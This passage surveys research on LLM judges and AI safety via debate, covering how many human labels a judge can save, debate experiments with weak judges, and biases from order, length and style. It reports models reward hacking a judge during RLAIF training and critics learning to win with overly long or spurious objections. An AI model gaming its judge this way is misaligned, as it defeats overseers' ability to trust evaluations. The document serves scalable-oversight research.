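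The prompt can make more difference than the model. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), the small Claude Haiku 4.5 was 94.8% accurate with a basic prompt, and the larger Claude Sonnet 5 was 96.8% accurate. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 99.6% with the basic prompt and 82.3% with a long one. Paying for a stronger judge gains little when the task is this easy for all the judges.

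Small judges are riskier when the right verdict is less clear. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value of AI work, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini judge the same comparisons. Any two of them agreed on only 72% to 77% of verdicts. Experts agreed with Flash-Lite on 23 of 32 decisions, or 72%, but with so few decisions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%.

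So a stronger judge is a sensible default for anyone who wants correct verdicts, but it still needs testing, because general ability doesn't predict one-sided errors like those in *Legal Research Bench* or weak spots like the one in *PLawBench*. Testing the judge on a few hundred answers with known labels, taken from the task in question, would reveal both kinds of problem.

### How many human labels a judge can save

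Developers eventually have to evaluate a new model that is better than any available judge. They can combine the judge's verdicts with some human labels, using methods such as prediction-powered inference, to estimate how often the new model is right. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

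The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Every answer is either right or wrong, and so is every verdict. Human labels count as the truth.
- People label a random sample of the answers, and the judge can label as many as anyone likes.
- The estimate must be right on average, and it uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the questions.
- The judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are.

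The limit depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, ρ. As before, θ is the share of the model's answers that are correct, p is the share the judge accepts, and TPR is the share of correct answers it accepts:

ρ² = [θ / (1 − θ)] × (TPR − p)² / [p(1 − p)]

Largest possible saving factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues show that under these assumptions ρ² can't exceed one half, so the factor can't exceed 2. At a factor of 2, 500 human labels plus unlimited judge verdicts are as good as 1,000 human labels alone.

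If a model is right 90% of the time and the judge is also right 90% of the time, on correct and wrong answers alike, the judge accepts 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 of the answers, so p is 0.82. Then ρ² is 9 × 0.08² / (0.82 × 0.18), or about 0.39, and the factor is about 1.64. The developers would need about 610 human labels instead of 1,000.

A judge with 90% accuracy saves developers little work when only 10% of the answers are wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, it rejects 90 of the 100 wrong ones, but also 90 of the 900 correct ones. Half of its rejections are false alarms, so developers still can't tell whether a rejected answer is wrong. As models improve and make fewer mistakes, a judge has to be more accurate to be useful for finding them.

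A judge that is much better than the model can save far more labels. If the model is right 60% of the time and the judge is right 95% of the time, whether the answer is correct or wrong, the factor is about 5.1, so roughly 200 labels can replace 1,000. Dorner and colleagues give a general version of the limit for this case. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 4, and one that makes a quarter as many can reduce it by at most a factor of 8.

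These are upper limits, and a judge can be more accurate than the model it judges and still save very little. The over-endorsing judge from earlier accepts 96% of correct answers and rejects 25% of wrong ones. If 60% of a model's answers are correct, this judge is right 67.6% of the time, so the limit of 2 doesn't apply to it. Its factor is still only 1.11, because it accepts most answers, right or wrong, and its verdicts therefore give little information about any particular answer.

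Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, using the leading models of 2024 as judges, and on MT-Bench, using GPT-4. The factor stayed below 2 except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often well below 2. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor rose slightly above 2 for the weaker Llama 3 70B but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge. The saving on R-Judge in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* is in the same range, at a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.6.

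Using a weak judge's answers in place of human labels can rank models that are better than the judge in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and developers use its answers as the answer key. One model gets those 84 right and four more, and a better model gets those 84 right and eight more. Both models' wrong answers match the key, because the judge got those questions wrong too, but their additional correct answers don't. The first model therefore scores 96, and the better model scores only 92.

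Real models don't nest so neatly, and questions with more than two options weaken the effect. But when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of MMLU questions correctly, to grade the ten best models on a public leaderboard, the ranking changed considerably. They also show that a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time is certain to rank two models correctly only if their accuracies differ by more than 30 points. Most judges will do better than this worst case, but leading models often differ by only two or three points.

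Dorner and colleagues mention that the limit of 2 can be exceeded on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, and on tasks with enough data to train a specialised judge. Spreading the human labels more cleverly over different kinds of question also helps, but in their tests this rarely got past a factor of 2 for the best models.

Debate could be another way to escape the limit. The theorem compares the model's accuracy with the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, not with how well the judge answers alone, so a weak judge would not be bound by it if hearing both sides made the judge more accurate than the model. On Kenton and colleagues' text-only tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 84% of the time on its own, so a weaker judge would have had to be right more than 84% of the time after the debate.

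## When a debate helps a weak judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, gave the original reason to expect that a debate could make a weak judge more accurate. They claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they leave it to experiments to find out where this is true. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. A false claim has a flaw that the opponent can find and point out.
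2. The judge can check the flaw once someone has pointed it out.
3. The judge's verdict follows from that check.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are really 168. She must split her total, so she might say that 95 are below 500 and 75 are above. If the total is wrong, at least one of the parts must be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks the wrong part, which is the 75, and Alice has to split that as well. After about ten splits they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, and the judge tests that number. The judge never has to count the primes, and doubling the range adds only one more split.

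To put this more generally, let q be the question, x Alice's answer and y Bob's criticism, and let H(q, x, y) = 1 mean that the judge sides with Alice. With one answer and one criticism, Alice can be sure of winning if:

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further speech adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues prove that with enough speeches and perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. They present the result as an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes.

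Each premise can fail. An honest Alice has to know the right count before she can defend it, and nobody knows a fast way to count primes among very large numbers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the 2018 argument assumed an honest debater who could carry out an exponential number of steps. They design protocols in which the honest debater needs far fewer steps, even against a dishonest opponent who can carry out exponentially many.

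Debate can also fail because of the judge. If the dispute is about a proof thousands of pages long, the debaters have to narrow it to a step that the judge can check without understanding most of the terms. A judge who already believes a false claim may keep believing it whatever the debater arguing against it shows. Irving and colleagues expected debate to work above some threshold of judging ability, but didn't know whether people were above it.

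The only experiment with results in "AI Safety via Debate" used a small image classifier as the judge. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, one argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the classifier had seen six. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. With pixels chosen by the two programs, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't. The programs could choose pixels but couldn't lie about them, so the experiment shows that opponents can select useful evidence but provides little information about whether a judge can follow an argument.

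### Five pairings of debaters and judges

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested proposer-critic debate on tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. One model both wrote the answer and criticized it, and a weaker model from the same family judged. Google DeepMind's 2024 experiments had found little or no benefit from debate on such tasks.

The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. The critic first stated its position on the answer, with reasons, and both sides then gave two rounds of speeches. Each debate was compared with an open consultancy on the same answer.

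The table shows how often each model solved the tasks by itself and how many macro-F1 points the judge gained when a debate replaced the consultancy.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debaters solve | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
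| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

Debate helped three of the five judges. The gain for Qwen3.5-35B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, so the range is about 7 to 16 points. The other two judges showed no gain, but the experiment would probably have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points, so debate could still have helped them slightly.

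Most of the improvement came from less over-endorsement. Acceptances of a wrong answer fell from 16.0% of all verdicts after a consultancy to 8.7% after a debate for Qwen3.5-35B, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus 4.5. These figures understate the problem because most of the answers were correct. After a debate, the judges still accepted many of the wrong answers: roughly 33% for Qwen (down from 61%), 22% for Gemini (down from 49%) and 47% for Opus (down from 70%).

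Part of this fall only reversed an increase caused by the proposer's own speeches. When Opus 4.5 saw the answer without any speeches, wrong acceptances made up 16.0% of its verdicts, slightly fewer than after a debate. More often, it wrongly rejected correct answers, which made up another 21.0% of its verdicts. The proposer's explanation prevented most of these wrong rejections but made Opus accept more wrong answers, and adding the critic made it somewhat more likely to reject answers again.

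### Whether the critic knows better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues find that debate helped when two conditions were met. The critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. The judge also had to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

Whether a critic helps depends on how well it checks answers compared with the judge. All the debater models were better at checking answers than at producing them (they solved 60% to 74% of the tasks and judged 76% to 91% of the answers correctly), but two pairings still showed no gain. The table compares critics and judges by macro-F1, with the critics' scores calculated from the published counts of their verdicts. The last two columns show how often the judge did some checking of its own.

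| Judge | Critic | Judge, answer only | Judge, answer and critic's opening | Checks without a critic | Checks with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

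The first three judges ended up about as good as their critics. The critic for gpt-oss-20B performed worse than gpt-oss-20B did alone, so the judge had nothing to gain from it.

The critics' mistakes also show a limit to the first premise. Even if a false claim always has a flaw, the opponent has to be good enough to find it. The critics agreed with 22% of the wrong answers in the Gemini pairing and with about half in the Opus and gpt-oss pairings. When they agreed, nobody told the judge about a flaw, although a hidden test or grid proved that one existed.

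Critics also attacked correct answers in 0.8% to 1.7% of the puzzle debates and 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates. In one programming debate, the critic traced a correct program step by step but left out the line that lowers a counter, so its trace ended in the wrong result. When the proposer pointed to the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. Elasky and colleagues think such errors are rarer on the puzzles because a made-up rule soon conflicts with the worked examples, whereas a false trace looks plausible to a judge that doesn't run the program.

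### Whether the judge checks the critic

On one programming problem, the critic's argument helped the judge find an error it had missed without the debate. The task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes, in which the subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted any total at least as large as the number of nodes. When Qwen3.5-35B judged the program alone, it checked the examples in the problem, found that they worked and accepted the program. The critic then argued that the smallest possible total for n nodes is 2n − 1. The judge worked this out itself, tried three nodes with a total of 3, and correctly rejected the program after finding that even the flattest tree gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

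In another debate, gpt-oss-20B failed to make an easier check. The critic said that the program failed when the input was zero, and it did, printing 4 instead of 1. The judge wrote out a table in which the program had a special case for zero and printed 1, but the code had no such case. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. This debate failed at the third premise, since the flaw was real, the critic had named the input, and the judge only had to follow three lines of code to check it.

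Claude Opus produced the rates in the table by reading samples of correct verdicts and recording whether the judge had done its own derivation, trace or test. No person has checked these labels, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the rate for gpt-oss-20B fell from 67–82% to 16–31% when a critic took part, which is too large a drop to be explained by labelling errors unless Claude Opus labelled debates differently from consultancies.

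It is less clear that debate works because the judge checks. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in two, so the experiment didn't test a good critic with a judge that doesn't check. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later post by the same researchers, also reports figures that are hard to reconcile with careful checking. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, roughly the share of answers it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The researchers conclude that much of the time the judge probably accepted the critic's view without checking it.

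The questions that critics get wrong are harder, which explains some of the drop. But the drop was larger for this judge than for gpt-oss-20B or Qwen3-4B, the two that supposedly deferred to the critic. A judge can write out a long verification and still arrive at the critic's answer. Of the two conditions, this evidence better supports the need for a critic that is better than the judge.

The same debaters can also affect judges' accuracy differently. Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% after it (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). Sonnet 4's fall could be due to chance. Still, the two judges started with nearly the same accuracy and had very different results after the same kind of debate, so a developer can't tell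 from a judge's initial accuracy alone whether debate will help it.

### Rebuttals, stronger judges and prompts

Elasky and colleagues also removed the speeches that followed the critic's opening. For the three judges that gained from debate, this did not measurably change macro-F1, and 94% to 99% of individual verdicts stayed the same. They estimate that, with Claude Opus, removing these speeches cuts the cost per puzzle from $1.55 to $0.76.

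On programming, giving the two Qwen judges a second consultant instead of a critic didn't help. It made no significant difference to Qwen3.5-35B and lowered Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 by 5.6 points. The judge seems to need an independent opinion of the answer, which a second advocate doesn't provide.

An answer and one criticism therefore seem to be enough for anyone who only needs a verdict. The result is less encouraging for the 2018 argument by Irving and colleagues. Those are only the first two steps of the game they describe, and the game's theoretical power comes from the long series of replies that narrows a dispute. These debates were useful without any narrowing, so they don't show that narrowing works.

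The gain from debate over consultancy depended heavily on how well the judge did after a consultancy. Elasky and colleagues rejudged the programming transcripts from Qwen3.5-122B with a stronger judge, a simpler prompt, or both. The original prompt included instructions to trace an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, mark an answer wrong only after finding an input on which it fails, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. The simpler prompt omitted these instructions. The table shows the gains.

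| Judge | Original prompt | Simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +3.3 | +1.9 (not significant) |

Macro-F1 after a debate stayed between 0.833 and 0.847 with either judge and either prompt. After a consultancy, it rose from 0.692 with the weaker judge and original prompt to 0.820 with the stronger judge and simpler prompt. About half of debate's original 14-point advantage over consultancy came from a prompt that made the consultancy judge worse. The prompt's instructions to be sceptical seem to have led the judge to invent faults. For example, it rejected a correct program because of a bug that the preceding line of code already prevented.

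With the simpler prompt, the smaller judge did slightly better after a debate (0.847) than the larger judge did after a consultancy (0.820). So a critic can make up for a weaker judge, which is what supervision needs when no stronger judge exists.

But a simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's macro-F1 by 2 to 7 points, depending on the format, partly because the judge more often gave verdicts that the program couldn't read. Debate produced no significant gain for this judge with either prompt.

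### Mathematics, and a dispute over the metric

In June 2026 Elasky and colleagues added competition mathematics for three of the pairings. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 for all eight combinations of pairing and task. The last column is the change in balanced accuracy from consultancy to debate, in percentage points, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Balanced accuracy |
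|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +14.0 (6.3 to 22.1) |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +13.1 (4.8 to 21.2) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.3 (10.8 to 17.5) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.1 (−1.1 to 3.1) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.4) |
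| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +6.3 (3.2 to 9.5) |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +5.8 (2.6 to 9.2) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +2.3 (−0.8 to 5.2) |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations and made no significant difference in the other three. Debate helped the gpt-oss judge on mathematics but not on programming, so whether it helps depends on the task as well as the models.

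Debate compares less favourably with showing the judge only the answer. On mathematics, all three judges did worse after a consultancy than when they saw only the answer. With debate, gpt-oss-20B had the same macro-F1 as with the answer alone, and Qwen3-4B had a lower one. A developer who already shows either of these two judges only the answer would have no reason to add a debate for mathematics.

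The mathematics results also depend on an answer key that counts a solution as correct if it reaches the right number, even by faulty reasoning. A judge that spots the bad reasoning and rejects the solution is therefore counted as wrong. The researchers had left mathematics out of their May paper because of this problem, and in one of their pilot debates the critic had approved a solution with the right number but faulty reasoning.

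Julian Michael, who led the 2023 hidden-passage experiment with human debaters, raised two objections in a comment on the post. One was that judges accept the answer more often in consultancy, so debate could score higher on macro-F1, which favours balanced verdicts, even if judges were guessing in both settings. He gives scores of 0.5 for a judge that accepts half the answers at random and 0.18 for one that accepts 90%. If half the answers are correct, the second score is about 0.40, so the bias is real but smaller than he suggests.

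The researchers acknowledged that different acceptance rates could affect the judge's scores, and tested how much. On programming, Qwen3.5-35B accepted 79.0% of answers after debates and 86.4% after consultancies. Random judges with these acceptance rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point. The actual difference was 14 points.

They also calculated Youden's J, which is zero for any judge that guesses:

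J = TPR + TNR − 1

J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so all five gains are significant on J, as they are in the last column of the table. This settles the objection about whether the gains exist, but Michael's worry still applies to the size of one of them. For Qwen3.5-35B on mathematics, debate added 15.5 points of macro-F1 but only 6.3 of balanced accuracy and 2.5 of plain accuracy.

Michael also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary. He thought the set-up was closer to a grader with some extra help, and that research on oversight should test debaters who are trying to win. The researchers agreed that their debate was collaborative, but defended it as the fairer comparison with open consultancy. They said they want to train models on both versions.

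In the 2018 proposal, the debaters could also choose the same answer, but only one of them could win, unlike in these experiments. Michael is right that they leave out the hard case, in which a debater benefits from deceiving the judge.

### Training debaters to win

Training creates that case because it rewards whatever convinces the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters based on Llama 3 8B on the hidden-passage task. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge, because the ordinary version sided with a consultant 72% of the time and gave overconfident probabilities.

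The debaters first learned from transcripts of earlier debates and then from debates against themselves. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and both versions of the debate ran to the end. If the judge's final confidence in that side was r₁ after one speech and r₂ after the other, the training target was:

P(first speech is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

With confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, the target is 0.80. Training then made the debater favour the first speech to about that degree. Neither step used the correct answer, so training rewarded a speech for the wrong side as much as an equally convincing speech for the right one.

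After training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. Training consultants in the same way made them more convincing but didn't make the judge more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training, while the consultants seem to have quoted less and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' success also carried over to an untrained GPT-4o judge better than the consultants' did, which suggests that the consultants had learned weaknesses specific to one judge.

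However, refutation contributed little to the improvement. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading speeches by two consultants who had never seen each other's. The judge was as accurate after single-round debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that the judge benefited mainly from seeing the evidence for both sides together. This supports debate as a way of bringing out evidence, but it doesn't support the claim that lies are easy to refute.

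*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is closer to how developers train models now. It used reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge's verdicts serve as the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate, the model being trained also played a critic. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. The critic gains by talking the judge out of a correct answer, so the rewards are adversarial in the way Michael wanted.

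In the baseline, which had no critic, the model soon learned reward hacking: its reward from the judge kept rising while its solutions got worse. Kenton and colleagues tracked this by measuring the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which fell steadily in the baseline but held up much longer with a critic. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly from the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the model trained on the answer key.

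The stability matters more than the two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long.

An even weaker judge led to faster hacking, but letting the solver reply to the critic offset this. Replies may therefore help more in training than they did in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, where nobody had optimised the speeches against the judge.

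Debate worked only with a limit on the length of the criticism. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it cut short some criticisms that needed more room. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained without such restrictions will probably learn to exploit the judge. They report that this happened in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues the same year, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

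Without an answer key, a critic that wins almost every debate is easy to notice, but noticing one that wins slightly too often, by attacking correct answers in ways a particular judge tends to believe, would be much harder. The researchers could rule this out only because they had the correct answers to compare with the judge's verdicts.

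## Errors from order, length, style and prior belief

The critic that kept winning by writing longer criticisms was exploiting a bias in its judge. A judge is biased when a feature irrelevant to correctness, such as the order of two answers or the length of a speech, pushes its verdicts in a particular direction. Researchers measure a bias by changing only that feature and counting how many verdicts change and in which direction.

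Order is the easiest feature to test because swapping two answers doesn't change their wording. Length is harder to test because a longer answer usually contains more information. The judge's opinion is the hardest because researchers can't remove it by editing the prompt.

### Biased judges and inconsistent judges

Suppose two judges each read 100 debates twice, once with the correct side first and once with it second. The table shows invented results for a biased judge and for one that is merely inconsistent.

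| Side picked in the two orders | Biased judge | Inconsistent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side both times | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong side both times | 10 | 10 |
| Whichever side came first, both times | 27 | 15 |
| Whichever side came second, both times | 3 | 15 |

The biased judge and the inconsistent judge each change their verdict on 30 debates when the order of the sides is swapped. Both are right 75% of the time overall, because a judge that picks the same position twice is right once and wrong once. The biased judge is right 87% of the time when the correct side comes first and 63% when it comes second, while the inconsistent judge is right 75% of the time in either order.

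The last two rows of the table give the size of the bias:

position bias = share of pairs with the first side picked both times − share with the second side picked both times

This is 0.24 for the biased judge and zero for the inconsistent one. Both judges change 30% of their verdicts when the order changes. Norman and colleagues reported this measure for their 21 judges. It shows how much order matters, but not whether a judge favours the first answer or the second.

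### Position, length and style in five judges

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured four biases in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. One of the four, self-preference, depends on who wrote an answer. The other three concern position, length and style. To test these, Soumik used pairs of answers to 50 questions that were meant to be equally good, so that an unbiased judge should call a tie. Any lean towards one side then counts as bias:

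bias score = share of verdicts for the answer with the feature − share for the answer without it

If a judge picks the longer answer in 70% of pairs, picks the shorter one in 20% and declares a tie in 10%, its length bias is 0.5.

The position test used two identical answers. The length test compared a short answer (64 words on average) with an expanded version (178 words on average) that was supposed to add no new facts. The style test compared the same content in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and in plain prose, in both orders. The table gives the style and length scores with a plain prompt, and the length scores with two more elaborate prompts.

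| Judge | Style | Length | Length, with written reasoning | Length, with reasoning, a rubric and both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, and Soumik concludes that style is the dominant bias. That ranking is partly a product of the tests. The position test used identical answers, which are an obvious tie, while the style test gave judges a visible difference between markdown and prose that they could use to break a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro's style score of 0.76 means that formatting nearly always decides its choice when the content is equal, but whether formatting would outweigh a factual error is untested. Testing that would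 require putting wrong answers in markdown and right ones in prose.

Order matters more on ordinary pairs than on identical ones. Soumik also ran the judges on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, first in one order and then in both, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. Ties rose from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o. Across the five judges, verdicts for the first answer fell by 162 and verdicts for the second by 78. A judge that was only inconsistent would have lost roughly equal numbers of each, so these judges lean towards the first answer. The net lean is 84 out of 2,000 verdicts, or about 0.04, which agrees with the result on identical answers. But about 12% of verdicts changed with the order, which the bias score alone doesn't show. Some of those changes may have come from ordinary randomness between runs.

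The models' preference for markdown could be justified if markdown makes answers easier to read. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the style pairs without knowing which version would come first. They chose markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. On the same pairs, the Gemini models chose markdown 97% and 90% of the time, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Soumik excluded a third reader who had picked the first answer all 30 times, which was a far stronger position bias than any of the models had.

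The human figure comes from only two readers, one of whom designed the study, but the gap between people and the Gemini models is too large for sampling error to explain. The human figure is also only partly relevant to a judge of correctness, since formatting doesn't make an answer true even if readers like it.

The preference for markdown varies with the subject. Claude's score was 1.00 on mathematics and factual questions but zero on creative writing, where GPT-4o leaned towards prose (−0.45). Each of these figures comes from ten questions shown in both orders. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may be useful in technical answers, in which case part of the score isn't bias.

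The length results are less secure than the style results. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one in 50 pairs, which could easily be chance. For GPT-4o, the difference was two pairs. The positive scores for Llama and the two Gemini models may partly reflect a preference for the first answer. The supposed expansion always came first, but in 16 of the 50 pairs it was shorter than the original, so the longer answer wasn't padded. The longer answer was therefore first in 34 pairs and second in 16, and a judge that always picked the first answer would have a length bias of 0.36. Order can't be the whole explanation, because judging in both orders moved the length scores by at most 0.16, and Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro started at 0.40 or higher.

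Soumik tried to separate length from quality with 25 more pairs, each comparing a complete answer of about 485 words with the same answer cut to about 182. The judges preferred the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. This doesn't show whether they valued completeness or just liked long answers. The complete answer also always came first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have scored 100%.

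### Which remedies helped

Soumik compared a plain judging prompt with eight alternatives: judging in both orders, scoring each answer on a five-part rubric, reasoning in writing before the verdict, taking a majority of three runs, using a panel of different models, supplying a reference answer, and two combinations of these. The table shows how often the judges matched human labels on the 400 MT-Bench pairs under five of the nine methods. In the "combined" method, the judge gives reasoning and rubric scores together and judges the pair in both orders.

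| Judge | Plain | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

Testing four remedies on five judges gives 20 comparisons with the plain prompt. If no remedy worked, on average one of the 20 would still have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The Holm–Bonferroni correction guards against this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails.

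The combined method met the corrected significance threshold of 0.05/18, or about 0.0028, for Claude and for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The p-value for written reasoning with Claude was 0.0009 in a regression that allows for some questions being harder than others, but 0.004 in McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the two prompts gave different results (written reasoning did better in 62 and worse in 33). The paper therefore counts three successes in some places and two in others. Two other improvements, judging in both orders for Flash and the combined method for Llama, had p-values below 0.05 but missed the corrected threshold. Nothing made a significant difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o, though the experiment would probably not have detected gains smaller than four or five points.

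A remedy can bring a judge into closer agreement with people without removing a bias. The human labels are ties on 24% of the pairs, while four of the five judges called a tie on only 3% or 4% with the plain prompt. A judge that never calls a tie can match at most 76% of these labels. Judging in both orders produces many more ties, and some of them will match human ties, so agreement can rise even if the judge's preferences stay the same.

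Claude's style bias rose slightly under the combined method, from 0.68 to 0.73, while its agreement with people rose by 11.5 points. Written reasoning alone reduced style bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also increased the preference for longer answers in every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score stayed the same. Soumik found no method that reduced length bias across all the judges.

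LLMBar, a second benchmark in the study, is a better guide to tasks with a right answer. In each of its pairs, one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. With the plain prompt, the judges picked the better answer in 66.5% to 83.5% of about 200 pairs. Written reasoning raised Claude's score from 74.0% to 87.0%, a gain that remained significant after the correction, and no judge did worse with it. Judging in both orders lowered every judge's score, GPT-4o's by 11.1 points. The combined method lowered Llama's score from 66.5% to 53.5%, although it had helped Llama on MT-Bench.

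The losses come mostly from recording a tie when the judge gives opposite verdicts in the two orders. One of those verdicts is right, so a single verdict in a random order would be right half the time, while a tie is always wrong on a benchmark without ties. GPT-4o's 11-point drop is about what one would expect if 22% of its verdicts changed with the order. The same would happen in a debate with one correct side. Disagreement between the two orders is still a useful sign that the verdict is unreliable.

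### Order in debates

Swapping the order of the answers in a debate also swaps the order of the speeches. In the debates run by Kenton and colleagues, Alice's speech always comes first in the transcript, so a judge that favours her might be reacting to her answer's number, her speech's position, or both.

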